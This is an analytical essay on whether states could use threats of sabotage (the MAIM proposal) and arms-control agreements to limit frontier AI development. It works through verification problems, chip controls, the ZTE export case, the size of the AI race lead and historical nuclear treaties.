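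A data centre might cost 100 to build and earn 130 over its lifetime. A country that agrees not to build it gives up 30. Once it is built, the 100 is already spent, so a country that agrees to close it gives up 130. If the limit forbids only fully automated AI research and leaves 120 of the income, the country gives up 10. Heavy investment therefore makes a limit more expensive to accept, unless the limit is narrow.

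Civilian use also raises the harm from sabotage. If an attack would destroy only the data centre, H is also 130. Because p − q cannot exceed 1, the pressure cannot exceed 130, which is the loss from closing the data centre. Threatening only to destroy it therefore cannot persuade its owner to shut it down, since refusing risks no greater loss than complying would bring for certain. The threat would have to include further harm, such as deaths or a wider war. The narrow limit, by contrast, is worth accepting once p − q exceeds 10 ÷ 130, or about 8 percentage points.

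In this example, civilian use makes it hopeless to coerce a rival into a shutdown but fairly easy to coerce it into accepting a narrow limit. Compliance with a narrow limit is difficult to check, however. Anyone can see that a data centre has closed, but it is much harder to see that one kind of computation has stopped while permitted work continues in the same building.

Poor checking reduces the pressure to comply. In this example, the threatening state attacks whenever it believes its rival is cheating. If it recognises 60 per cent of violations and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of rivals that comply, p − q is 0.5. If the two kinds of computation look so alike that it recognises 50 per cent and wrongly accuses 45 per cent, p − q falls to 0.05. That is 5 points, below the 8 needed, so the target refuses even the less burdensome limit because complying would do little to protect it from attack.

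Better inspection could restore the gap, but it could also make espionage easier. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how fear of espionage and doubts about compliance can reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors see. Opponents of the agreement can then use the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Records of how a data centre used its chips might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise computing power in a crisis. Better analytical software helps inspectors find violations but also helps spies learn more from the same records.

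Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides never agreed on how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. AI rivals could also limit an agreement to what they can check without much intrusion, but that might leave out the most dangerous work.

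### Building the distinction in

The history of rockets shows that distinguishability can change, and Hickey argues that states can change it on purpose. His model is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He attributes the treaty's success to a precise line between banned and permitted weapons and to each side's confidence that it could identify the other's missiles. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched crews destroy them.

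Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons even required different types of missile to have distinguishing characteristics, which inspectors could use. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the banned SS-20 missile looked identical to the permitted SS-25, but inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

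For AI, Hickey suggests developing military models that differ clearly from commercial ones, forbidding certain abilities such as self-replication, and letting rival states test each other's models. He sees the most promise in using AI to search satellite and sensor data for signs of a violation, though he notes that this has had too little research. He also thinks limiting the weapons that states put AI into is more workable than limiting the models themselves. He concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, since its owner could change the software after they left.

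The INF Treaty gives only limited support for this, because all the missiles it covered were plainly military and inspectors had to tell one kind of missile from another. The rocket case is closer to AI because it involved telling a military technology from its civilian relative, but no treaty produced that difference. Engineers made space rockets larger and armies hid missiles in silos for their own reasons. Hickey's precedents show that states can mark military hardware for inspection, but they don't show that states can separate two uses of the same computer.

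*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains why inspection would be harder for AI. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium, but at a data centre they would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computation. The paper therefore favours controls built into the chips, which could monitor computation as it happens and perhaps prevent violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more optimistic about confidentiality, and sees unusual potential for checking large-scale AI without revealing confidential information. Daley agrees that an inspection system should prove compliance without revealing anything else, but he calls it conjecture whether that protection would hold against a hostile state.

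Vaynman and Volpe have since moved towards Hickey's view. In their chapter of a 2025 Perry World House and RAND collection, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. They expect companies to join because governments might pay more for compliant products, help with the cost of compliance, and exclude outsiders from profitable markets. No such cartel has tested the proposal.

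MAIM requires telling ordinary AI research apart from an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors. Both are civilian activities, and a company could start a recursion without a single military customer, so even a perfect label for military AI would not solve this central problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which also draws on Vaynman and Volpe, concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that limits on superintelligence could succeed without an ideal balance between transparency and secrecy. That is plausible if both governments fear superintelligence enough to accept some spying, but the scales for dual use do not measure how dangerous they think it is.

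### Who receives the threat and who can comply

In most of the nuclear cases a government owned the programme, received the threat and could order its own scientists to stop. In coercion over AI, the attacker would usually damage a company's property to influence a government, which would then have to make the company and its competitors obey.

The extra step can change the government's decision as well as its ability to carry the decision out. In the earlier example, H is 100, V is 45, p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, so the pressure is 50 and the government complies. If four companies must obey, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one disobeys is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. If the attacker treats any breach as a refusal, the government's risk of harm after ordering a halt becomes 0.66 × 0.1 + 0.34 × 0.6, or about 0.27. The pressure then falls to 33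 and the government refuses.

With these numbers, a government would comply only if it thought the chance of a breach was below 10 per cent. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of having several companies, because the same law and the same police would apply to all of them. It also assumes the attacker ignores the government's good faith. The problem would be smaller if a clause gave the government time to stop a disobedient company before anyone retaliated.

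Private firms also supplied nuclear programmes, so the nuclear era provides a partial test of how private ownership changes coercion. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan used private workshops and traders in several countries to supply centrifuge technology, and a factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities helped divert a ship carrying some of those parts. The following year the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt and enforce laws against private trade of this kind.

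Governments could restrain these suppliers once they knew what they were doing, but by then the network had operated for years. The suppliers were small, and their trade had few defenders. A frontier AI developer runs a legal business that its government may regard as a national asset, so the government would probably know much more about the developer's work but find it politically harder to stop that work.

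The chemical industry may be a better guide, since it is large, legal and mostly private. Vaynman and Volpe report that companies pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 to protect trade secrets. States still agreed on an intrusive inspection system, so private ownership influenced the treaty's terms but did not prevent it. However, a limit on frontier AI might require companies to give up a product central to their growth, which the chemical treaty did not.

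AI developers also have more influence over security than chemical companies did. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) concludes that arms control must treat companies as partners in verification as well as regulate them. Daley likewise expects laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers to carry out much of what states promise. These companies could give inspectors information that no government has, but some would lose business if an agreement worked.

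### ZTE, a company coerced directly

A foreign government can coerce a company directly. The United States did this to ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, for selling equipment to Iran and North Korea in violation of American export law.

ZTE first responded by hiding evidence. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2017) found that between January and March 2016 a 13-member team inside the company destroyed or altered records of its Iranian business and deleted the team's emails every night. In March 2017 ZTE accepted a settlement that included penalties of $892 million and a suspended order cutting it off from American suppliers. The department activated the order on 15 April 2018 because, it said, ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined the employees involved (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018).

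The ban covered even off-the-shelf components and threatened to put ZTE out of business, according to the law firm Wiley's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). PubKGroup notes that ZTE would have lost Qualcomm's chips and Google's Android operating system. On 7 June, after 53 days, the two sides announced a deal. ZTE would pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its management and accept a compliance team for ten years. The department ended the ban on 13 July, 89 days after it began (Thompson Hine, 2018).

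Few targets of nuclear threats gave way as quickly as ZTE, but the company met American demands only after Washington had carried out its threat. For about a year before that, the suspended order had failed to make ZTE keep its word. Sechser and Fuhrmann's strict definition of success for military threats excludes concessions won after the use of force, so a comparable result would count as a failure.

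The promise of relief was unusually clear. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Settlement Agreement* committed the agency to ending the ban once ZTE had paid the $1 billion and met the escrow terms, so ZTE could see what benefit each concession would bring. Washington also kept a new suspended ban for ten years, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross told a television interviewer that "we still retain the power to shut them down again", according to Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). ZTE believed the promise despite this lasting threat, probably because the agreement specified what would trigger the ban.

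How far this applies to AI depends on what the company must give up and what it needs from the coercing state. Washington asked ZTE for money, new managers and obedience to export law, and let it keep its main business. A demand to stop developing the best models would require a frontier developer to give up far more. ZTE also depended on American suppliers, much as the governments that Miller studied depended on American trade and troops. Export controls on chips give Washington similar leverage over Chinese AI companies as long as they need American technology. Beijing would need comparable leverage to coerce American developers, and the ZTE case provides no evidence that it has any.

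The ban also faced a political limit. PubKGroup attributes its lifting to an unusual intervention by the White House. The ban may have been hard to maintain because it was so severe, as Washington might not have wanted to close a major company. The same could happen with a ban that cut off a large AI company whose customers included firms in the coercing country.

### Whether governments can command AI companies

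The National Institute for Public Policy argues that American companies would more or less obey an AI treaty because domestic law would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It adds that China has an interest in slowing others down because it lags in foundation models and the hardware to run them.

If this is right, Beijing's control over its companies makes compliance possible but also makes organised cheating easier. The institute bases its prediction on Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control, so the prediction itself relies on applying evidence from other cases to AI. The prediction also assumes that American companies would face a binding law. The White House accord of September 2026 on AI is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a rival could not take it as proof that Washington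 can make its companies comply.

Some AI companies also voluntarily paused training in 2026. This is evidence that a developer can survive stopping work on important models, at least for a short time. It suggests that V may be smaller for a brief halt than the companies' investment would imply. But the companies chose when to stop and restart, so the pauses do not show that they would accept a longer halt in response to a foreign threat, or that their government could impose one on a company that wanted to continue.

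Governments have commanded private industry before. In 1942 the United States stopped the production of civilian cars so that factories could make weapons, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for the wartime bomb project. The Defense Production Act still gives the US government some of this power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that the government could use the act to make the chip designer NVIDIA prioritise a defence contract, such as one for chips that help inspectors verify an agreement.

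These precedents make it hard to argue that private ownership would permanently prevent compliance. A frightened government might quickly acquire the authority it needs. But the country was at war when the car makers complied, and military orders replaced their lost sales. Making a company put a government order first is also different from making it abandon its most valuable project, particularly when the demand comes from a foreign rival and politicians can call compliance surrender.

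The clearest evidence of whether a government can make AI companies comply would come from an order to stop a training run that a company wanted to continue. If the company stopped within days, its domestic competitors stopped similar work, and the halt survived a court challenge, other governments could reasonably conclude that the state can enforce compliance. If the company won an exemption or moved the work abroad, other governments should expect a threat against that state to achieve less than its leaders promise. A court challenge would be less informative in China, because outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had obeyed an order or been privately allowed to ignore it. Inspectors with access to the company's computing records could provide better evidence, if Beijing let them in.

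## How dispersed computing and fast progress change coercion

Even a government with complete control over its AI companies may have little to fear from a rival's threats, because the rival must be able to see what the companies are doing, stop it, and delay it long enough to matter. Attackers of nuclear programmes often failed at one or more of these. In 1991 American aircraft left some Iraqi nuclear sites untouched because the United States did not know about them, and by 2012 Iran had spread its programme over several sites. AI development could be easier or harder to stop than a nuclear programme. The most capable models need enormous data centres full of specialised chips, but much of what makes those data centres valuable is information, which their owners can copy or move.

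### What a threat can reach

Data centres are the exposed part of AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives four reasons for controlling AI through its chips: large numbers of chips can be detected, advanced training requires many of them, they are easy to count, and their supply chain is concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of an Amazon data-centre campus with 960 megawatts of nuclear power, roughly the output of a large reactor. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for advanced models.

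A trained model is harder to track and contain because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, fit in a file. Klyman and Piliero observe that other states can fairly easily notice a country moving reactors, fuel and scientists across borders, but nobody can do much to stop a released model from spreading. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to make the plutonium and test a copy. A state that stole a model's weights would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it.

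Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A commenter who defends MAIM replies that theft is arguably also a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft makes a poor threat, because a rival that can copy a model will probably do so whether or not the owner complies. If so, p and q in the earlier formula are equal, and the owner gains nothing by complying.

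An attack also can't destroy ideas that hundreds of engineers already know. Iraq's physicists survived the raid on Osirak and went on to run a larger programme. Arnold's AI example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms.

Renting computing abroad makes sabotage less attractive to a rival state and pressure on suppliers more attractive. If a company trains its model on chips in another country, a state that wants to sabotage the work has to attack a third country's property. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) warns that controls may drive customers towards the providers least able to monitor them. But the company still depends on its provider, and a government that persuades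 the provider to end the contract can stop the work without damaging anything. France could have done much the same to Iraq by withholding fuel for the Osirak reactor.

How much dispersal matters depends on what the threatening state wants to prevent. A criminal needs only one copy of a model, and running it takes far less computing than training it did. An intelligence recursion, MAIM's main target, would still need a great many chips working at once, so it is less dispersed than AI in general, at least for now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that dangerous work may need less computing over time, which would leave governments with more sites to watch, and smaller ones.

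### Chips compared with uranium

Sastry and colleagues examine the popular comparison between chips and uranium in detail:

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Centrifuge | Chip |
| Plant | Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| What the machine processes | Uranium | Data |
| Product | Enriched uranium | Trained model |
| Detection at a border | Radiation helps | Chips emit none |
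| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers for each controlled dual-use item | A single company at some steps |
| Effect of leaked information | A bomb design is rarely enough to build a bomb | Leaked weights let others skip the training |

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect: they depend on fewer suppliers, and a government that controls the only maker of an essential machine can deny it to everyone else. They are harder to detect, though, because much nuclear inspection works by matching radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium, and chip inspectors would need other methods.

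Sastry and colleagues still find the comparison encouraging, since states have managed the dangers of enrichment for decades and no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon. That success has mostly meant keeping bomb material from states and groups that lacked it, so it is better evidence that chips can be kept from newcomers than that threats would work between two powers that already own many.

Another difference is that the computing needed for a given AI ability falls as algorithms improve, while the uranium needed for a bomb changes little. That stability lets officials who try to prevent proliferation track a country's "breakout time", the minimum time it needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. If a dangerous AI ability took 100,000 chips today and the number halved each year, it would take 12,500 after three years. A monitoring system that looked only for sites with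 at least 50,000 chips would start to miss it after the first year.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a cap on the computing used in training would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing may affect when an ability spreads rather than whether it does.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker is more hopeful about verification. He considers one fairly narrow task, checking how developers train models on thousands of specialised chips, with the help of mechanisms built into the chips. For each obstacle, he looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame one at least as bad. For example, governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities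 were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation.

He concludes that verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control, but only if researchers develop secure and affordable checks that protect private data, and governments set up a limited system early, with powers they can extend quickly.

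The nuclear precedent shows why the second condition is hard to meet. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failure, but the IAEA's older safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Negotiators designed those safeguards for declared sites, partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find any others. States began using them in the early 1970s and added stronger inspection powers only in the late 1990s, after learning how close Iraq had come to a bomb. The stronger powers have been tested little. Baker knows of no state that tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while subject to them.

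*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* objects that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable method can predict the harm an AI system might do. This is compatible with Baker's argument, because he wants to check how developers use their chips, not predict what the resulting models will do. Checking chip use is enough to verify a limit on the amount of computing, but verifying a limit on dangerous abilities also requires predicting what a model will do.

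### Whether a rival could see the red line

MAIM's advocates expect inspections to come only after threats, so at first each state would depend on its own spies and satellites. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman doubts that these would reveal when a rival had reached superintelligence. American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and even with that evidence some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened. Rehman expects no equivalent way to detect superintelligence.

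His example is even less encouraging for MAIM than he suggests. The filters detected a bomb that already worked, whereas MAIM requires a state to recognise a project before it succeeds. The United States did badly at that with the Soviet project, and three weeks after the Soviet test, a Central Intelligence Agency estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

Wildeford and Delaney worry that data centres may be hidden or distributed, and that a rival may misjudge how dangerous a model is even when the work is done in the open. Progress may also come in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and that they can improve a model considerably after the main training. A foreign intelligence service would know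 less than the developers do. MIRI also thinks a red line at fully automated research comes so late that it leaves almost no time to react.

Arnold worries that Washington could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China was close to superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or it might miss a new algorithm that mattered more than the chips. If each government knows that the other could attack because of such a mistake, each has a reason to attack first.

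Foreign governments made both errors about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Before 1991, they missed much of it. In 2003, the United States invaded partly because it wrongly believed that Iraq had revived it.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that owners could not easily put frontier data centres underground, because the centres are so large and give off so much heat. They say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

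A data centre's size and heat help a rival find it, but not learn what is going on inside. The nuclear evidence supports the critics on this point. Baker reports that Iraq ran its secret programme in buildings next to the declared facilities that inspectors were visiting. An attacker could disable a building without knowing exactly what it was for, but its owner would then have less reason to believe that permitted work was safe from attack.

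The claim that a recursion would take months to years matters more, and no nuclear evidence bears on it because it depends on forecasts about AI research. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, in which case a threat to act only after it began would be useless.

The argument for imprecise red lines is based on an analogy with nuclear deterrence, but the analogy is loose. AI systems could begin recursive self-improvement without outsiders noticing, unlike a cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity. Rivals may also have not attacked the American grid for reasons unrelated to nuclear threats.

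Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would fear each other's AI projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But explicit threats could make those projects harder to detect, just as the raid on Osirak drove Iraq's nuclear work into secrecy. The main disagreement is whether that harm outweighs the benefit of clearer warnings, and the Iraqi case alone is not enough evidence to settle it.

MIRI argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, so it would have to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous. The history of nuclear inspections mostly supports MIRI. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and expanded to all declared facilities, without anyone threatening to bomb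 the states that accepted them. The 1994 crisis with North Korea came after inspectors found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Iraq is the exception, since it accepted intrusive inspections in 1991 after losing a war.

MIRI would move the red line back to something easier to see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. That would prohibit much ordinary business, so it faces the earlier trade-off that a broad limit is easier to check than a narrow one but much harder for the target to accept.

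### When the delay is longer than the lead

Detecting an AI project helps a rival only if the rival can stop it, and MIRI expects sabotage only to slow AI down. It notes that even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress. A few games are weak evidence, since players' choices depend on what the designers assume sabotage can do.

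A delay of a few months could change who comes first in AI, though it would usually disappoint someone trying to stop a rival from building a nuclear bomb. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

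Replacing a data centre can take months. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. An owner would lose less time if it had spare computing elsewhere, and more if it could not get new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

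In this example, the leader is six months from superintelligence and its rival is seven months behind the leader. The table shows what happens if an attack delays the leader by nine months.

| Case | Leader finishes | Rival finishes | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Month 6 | Month 13 | Leader, by 7 months |
| The leader loses 9 months | Month 15 | Month 13 | Rival, by 2 months |
| The same, but the rival works at half speed while the leader is stopped | Month 15 | Month 17½ | Leader, by 2½ months |
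| Both lose 9 months | Month 15 | Month 22 | Leader, by 7 months |

The half-speed case allows for a rival that learns from the leader's models and published ideas, and so slows down when the leader does. If L is the lead, D the delay and f the rival's speed during the delay as a share of its normal speed, the rival overtakes when

f × D > L.

The same nine-month delay would add only 7.5 per cent to the time remaining in a bomb programme that was ten years from success. It also would not change who finished first, because the attackers in most nuclear cases were not racing to build a bomb themselves. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq and Iran, and nearly all experts think Israel did when it bombed Osirak.

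The wartime attacks on heavy water in Norway are a closer parallel, because the Allies were also building a bomb and feared that Germany was ahead. Germany was far behind, which the Allies confirmed only late in the war, so the attacks could not have changed which side built a bomb first.

An attack that lets a rival overtake the leader may still do little to prevent the dangerous technology. In the second case, the attack delays the leader by nine months but delays superintelligence by only seven, from month 6 to month 13, because the rival finishes first. If the danger is that any developer might lose control of superintelligence, the attack has only postponed that danger.

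The size of the lead is also uncertain. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, which does not translate directly into months. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reopened the argument in July 2026 when it announced Kimi K3. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 beat the American model Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Results on tests a company chose itself are weak evidence, but these suggest that the size of the lead depends on what one measures. The true lead could also be longer than seven months if American companies have better models that they have not released.

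The same lead in months can mean a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, or about 8 points in seven months. If a recursion tripled that pace for the leader, the next seven months would bring about 25 points, as much as 21 months of ordinary progress. The commenter who defends MAIM also argues that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability. These conversions are rough, since Epoch also puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models at 8 points, but the lag at only four months.

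### More reason to threaten and less time to talk

If a short delay can make the leader lose first place, a rival has more reason to threaten to cause one. The leader would lose more from an attack, but also more from giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by Rehman and his colleagues at RAND that halting an AI project would hurt a state about as much as being attacked, since it loses the project either way. In that case the threat fails, as in the earlier example of an owner told to close a data centre.

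A mutual limit avoids much of this problem. If a leader with a seven-month lead stops for nine months and its rival does not, the leader falls two months behind, but if both stop, it keeps its lead. Fast progress therefore makes a one-sided demand harder to accept and a mutual limit relatively more attractive, provided each side can check that the other has stopped.

Agreements of that kind have usually taken much longer than seven months to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, three years after the oil and banking sanctions of 2012. At its recent pace, Epoch's index would rise by about 42 points in three years, roughly five times the average American lead. A limit that negotiators drafted at the start could be obsolete by the time they signed it,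 and the estimates of what each side had to lose could be too.

In an earlier example, talks had a 20 per cent chance of success in any one year, or 49 per cent over three years. If only six months remain, the chance is 1 − 0.8^½, or 11 per cent. Even if fear of sabotage doubled the yearly chance to 40 per cent, the chance over six months would be 23 per cent, less than half the chance over three years without that fear.

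Carrying out the attack might not help either. In the table's second case, the attack extends the time available from six months to 13. If it also halves the yearly chance of an agreement to 10 per cent, the chance of reaching one in time is 1 − 0.9^(13/12), which is again 11 per cent.

Governments and companies can sometimes settle quickly. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and ZTE reached a deal 53 days after Washington cut it off from American suppliers. In Cuba, the demand was simple and American aircraft could photograph the missiles as they left. ZTE faced a regulator that already had the legal power to impose and lift a penalty. To settle as quickly, two AI powers would need something similar, such as an agreed way to count chips and confirm that a data centre had stopped a particular kind of work.

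The parties would also need rules for leaving the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that the others have time to respond if a state outside the agreement starts to catch up. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

Most of this work has to be done before a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger of sabotage to give states a reason to build verification tools, and they may well be right. But if states begin only when a rival is six months from superintelligence, they will probably have no tested way to check a halt, however much both sides want one. Baker's limited early system would have to be running before the most serious threats began.

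## Choosing comparison cases when arms agreements are few

Governments deciding whether to prepare such a system want to know how often rivals have agreed to limit a technology and whether threats helped, but there are few cases to learn from. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her total includes settlements that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between countries on fairly good terms. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight.

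A limit on AI would need verification, and few past arms agreements required it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that required verification, but only two major ones in all other fields of arms control since the Second World War, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* covers only 22 agreements since the First World War, many of which other studies leave out.

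These lists cannot show how often negotiations succeed, because they leave out the talks that failed. They also cannot show whether threats help, because they do not compare disputes with and without threats.

### Why rivals so rarely agree

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals do not save some of that money by agreeing to arm less while keeping the same balance of power. They find the usual answer, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

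Their model has one state that could arm secretly and another that offers it concessions for holding back. If the second state detects cheating, it withdraws the concessions. Leaving out the lower value that states put on distant benefits, the first state keeps its word when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the cheating state gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of the attempt.

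Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The right-hand side is 8, and the left-hand side reaches 8 when τ is one-third, so monitoring has to detect at least a third of attempts. But beyond some level of access, inspectors learn so much that their government would rather attack or outbuild the other state than keep the deal. If that level is 0.5, anything between a third and a half will work, but if it is 0.25, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off.

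*The Manhattan Trap* suggests that a limit on superintelligence might survive imperfect checks, and the formula gives one reason why. If both governments fear disaster, they benefit more from avoiding the race. With S at 50, detecting about 7 per cent of attempts would be enough.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But they assume that a state can achieve only a little in secret before the other side reacts, and fast AI progress could make that assumption false. If λ were 0.3 and the other values stayed the same, the right-hand side would be 28, while even perfect monitoring would raise the left-hand side only to 20.

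Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how hostility can make the trade-off worse. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons work also protected Saddam, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding something.

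If Coe and Vaynman are right, a threat to sabotage data centres would give a rival more reason to want an agreement, but also more reason to refuse the inspections needed to make it work.

The evidence for the theory comes from Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman chose these settings for their variety and note that they account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. But there are only three settings, and other theories rely on some of the same events.

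The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed the SALT I agreements in 1972. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe use the same contrast to argue that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. The appendix also mentions that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, but that it had largely closed the gap by 1972. Because several things changed in those eight years, the comparison cannot show which mattered most. It should also count as only one case, even when it is cited in support of both theories.

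### What five or eight cases can show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals reached a deal in two of five disputes where one side threatened the other (40 per cent) and in two of eight where neither did (25 per cent). Threats would then appear to help.

To see how much such figures can bear, an analyst can start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before looking at any cases. After s successes in n cases, the plausibility of a rate x is proportional to

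xˢ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

The middle 95 per cent of this distribution runs from about 0.12 to 0.78 for two successes in five, and from about 0.07 to 0.60 for two in eight. These ranges mostly overlap, and the chance that the true success rate is higher with threats than without them is about 71 per cent. That estimate assumes the two groups of disputes were otherwise alike, but governments may save their threats for the hardest disputes.

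Bekaj's count of sanctions on weaker states would produce either range, depending on whether his two successes are out of five cases or eight. More cases would narrow the range, but slowly. With 20 successes in 50 cases, it would still run from about 0.28 to 0.54.

### Linked cases

The calculation treats each case as independent, but cases of nuclear coercion are usually linked. The United States was the coercer in most of the sanctions cases, so a change in its reputation could affect several outcomes at once. Governments also learn from each other, as North Korea did from Libya.

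Arms control agreements may also have common causes. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. If he is right, several Cold War treaties are evidence of what two dominant powers will do to stay dominant, but may be weaker evidence of how a leader and a challenger will behave.

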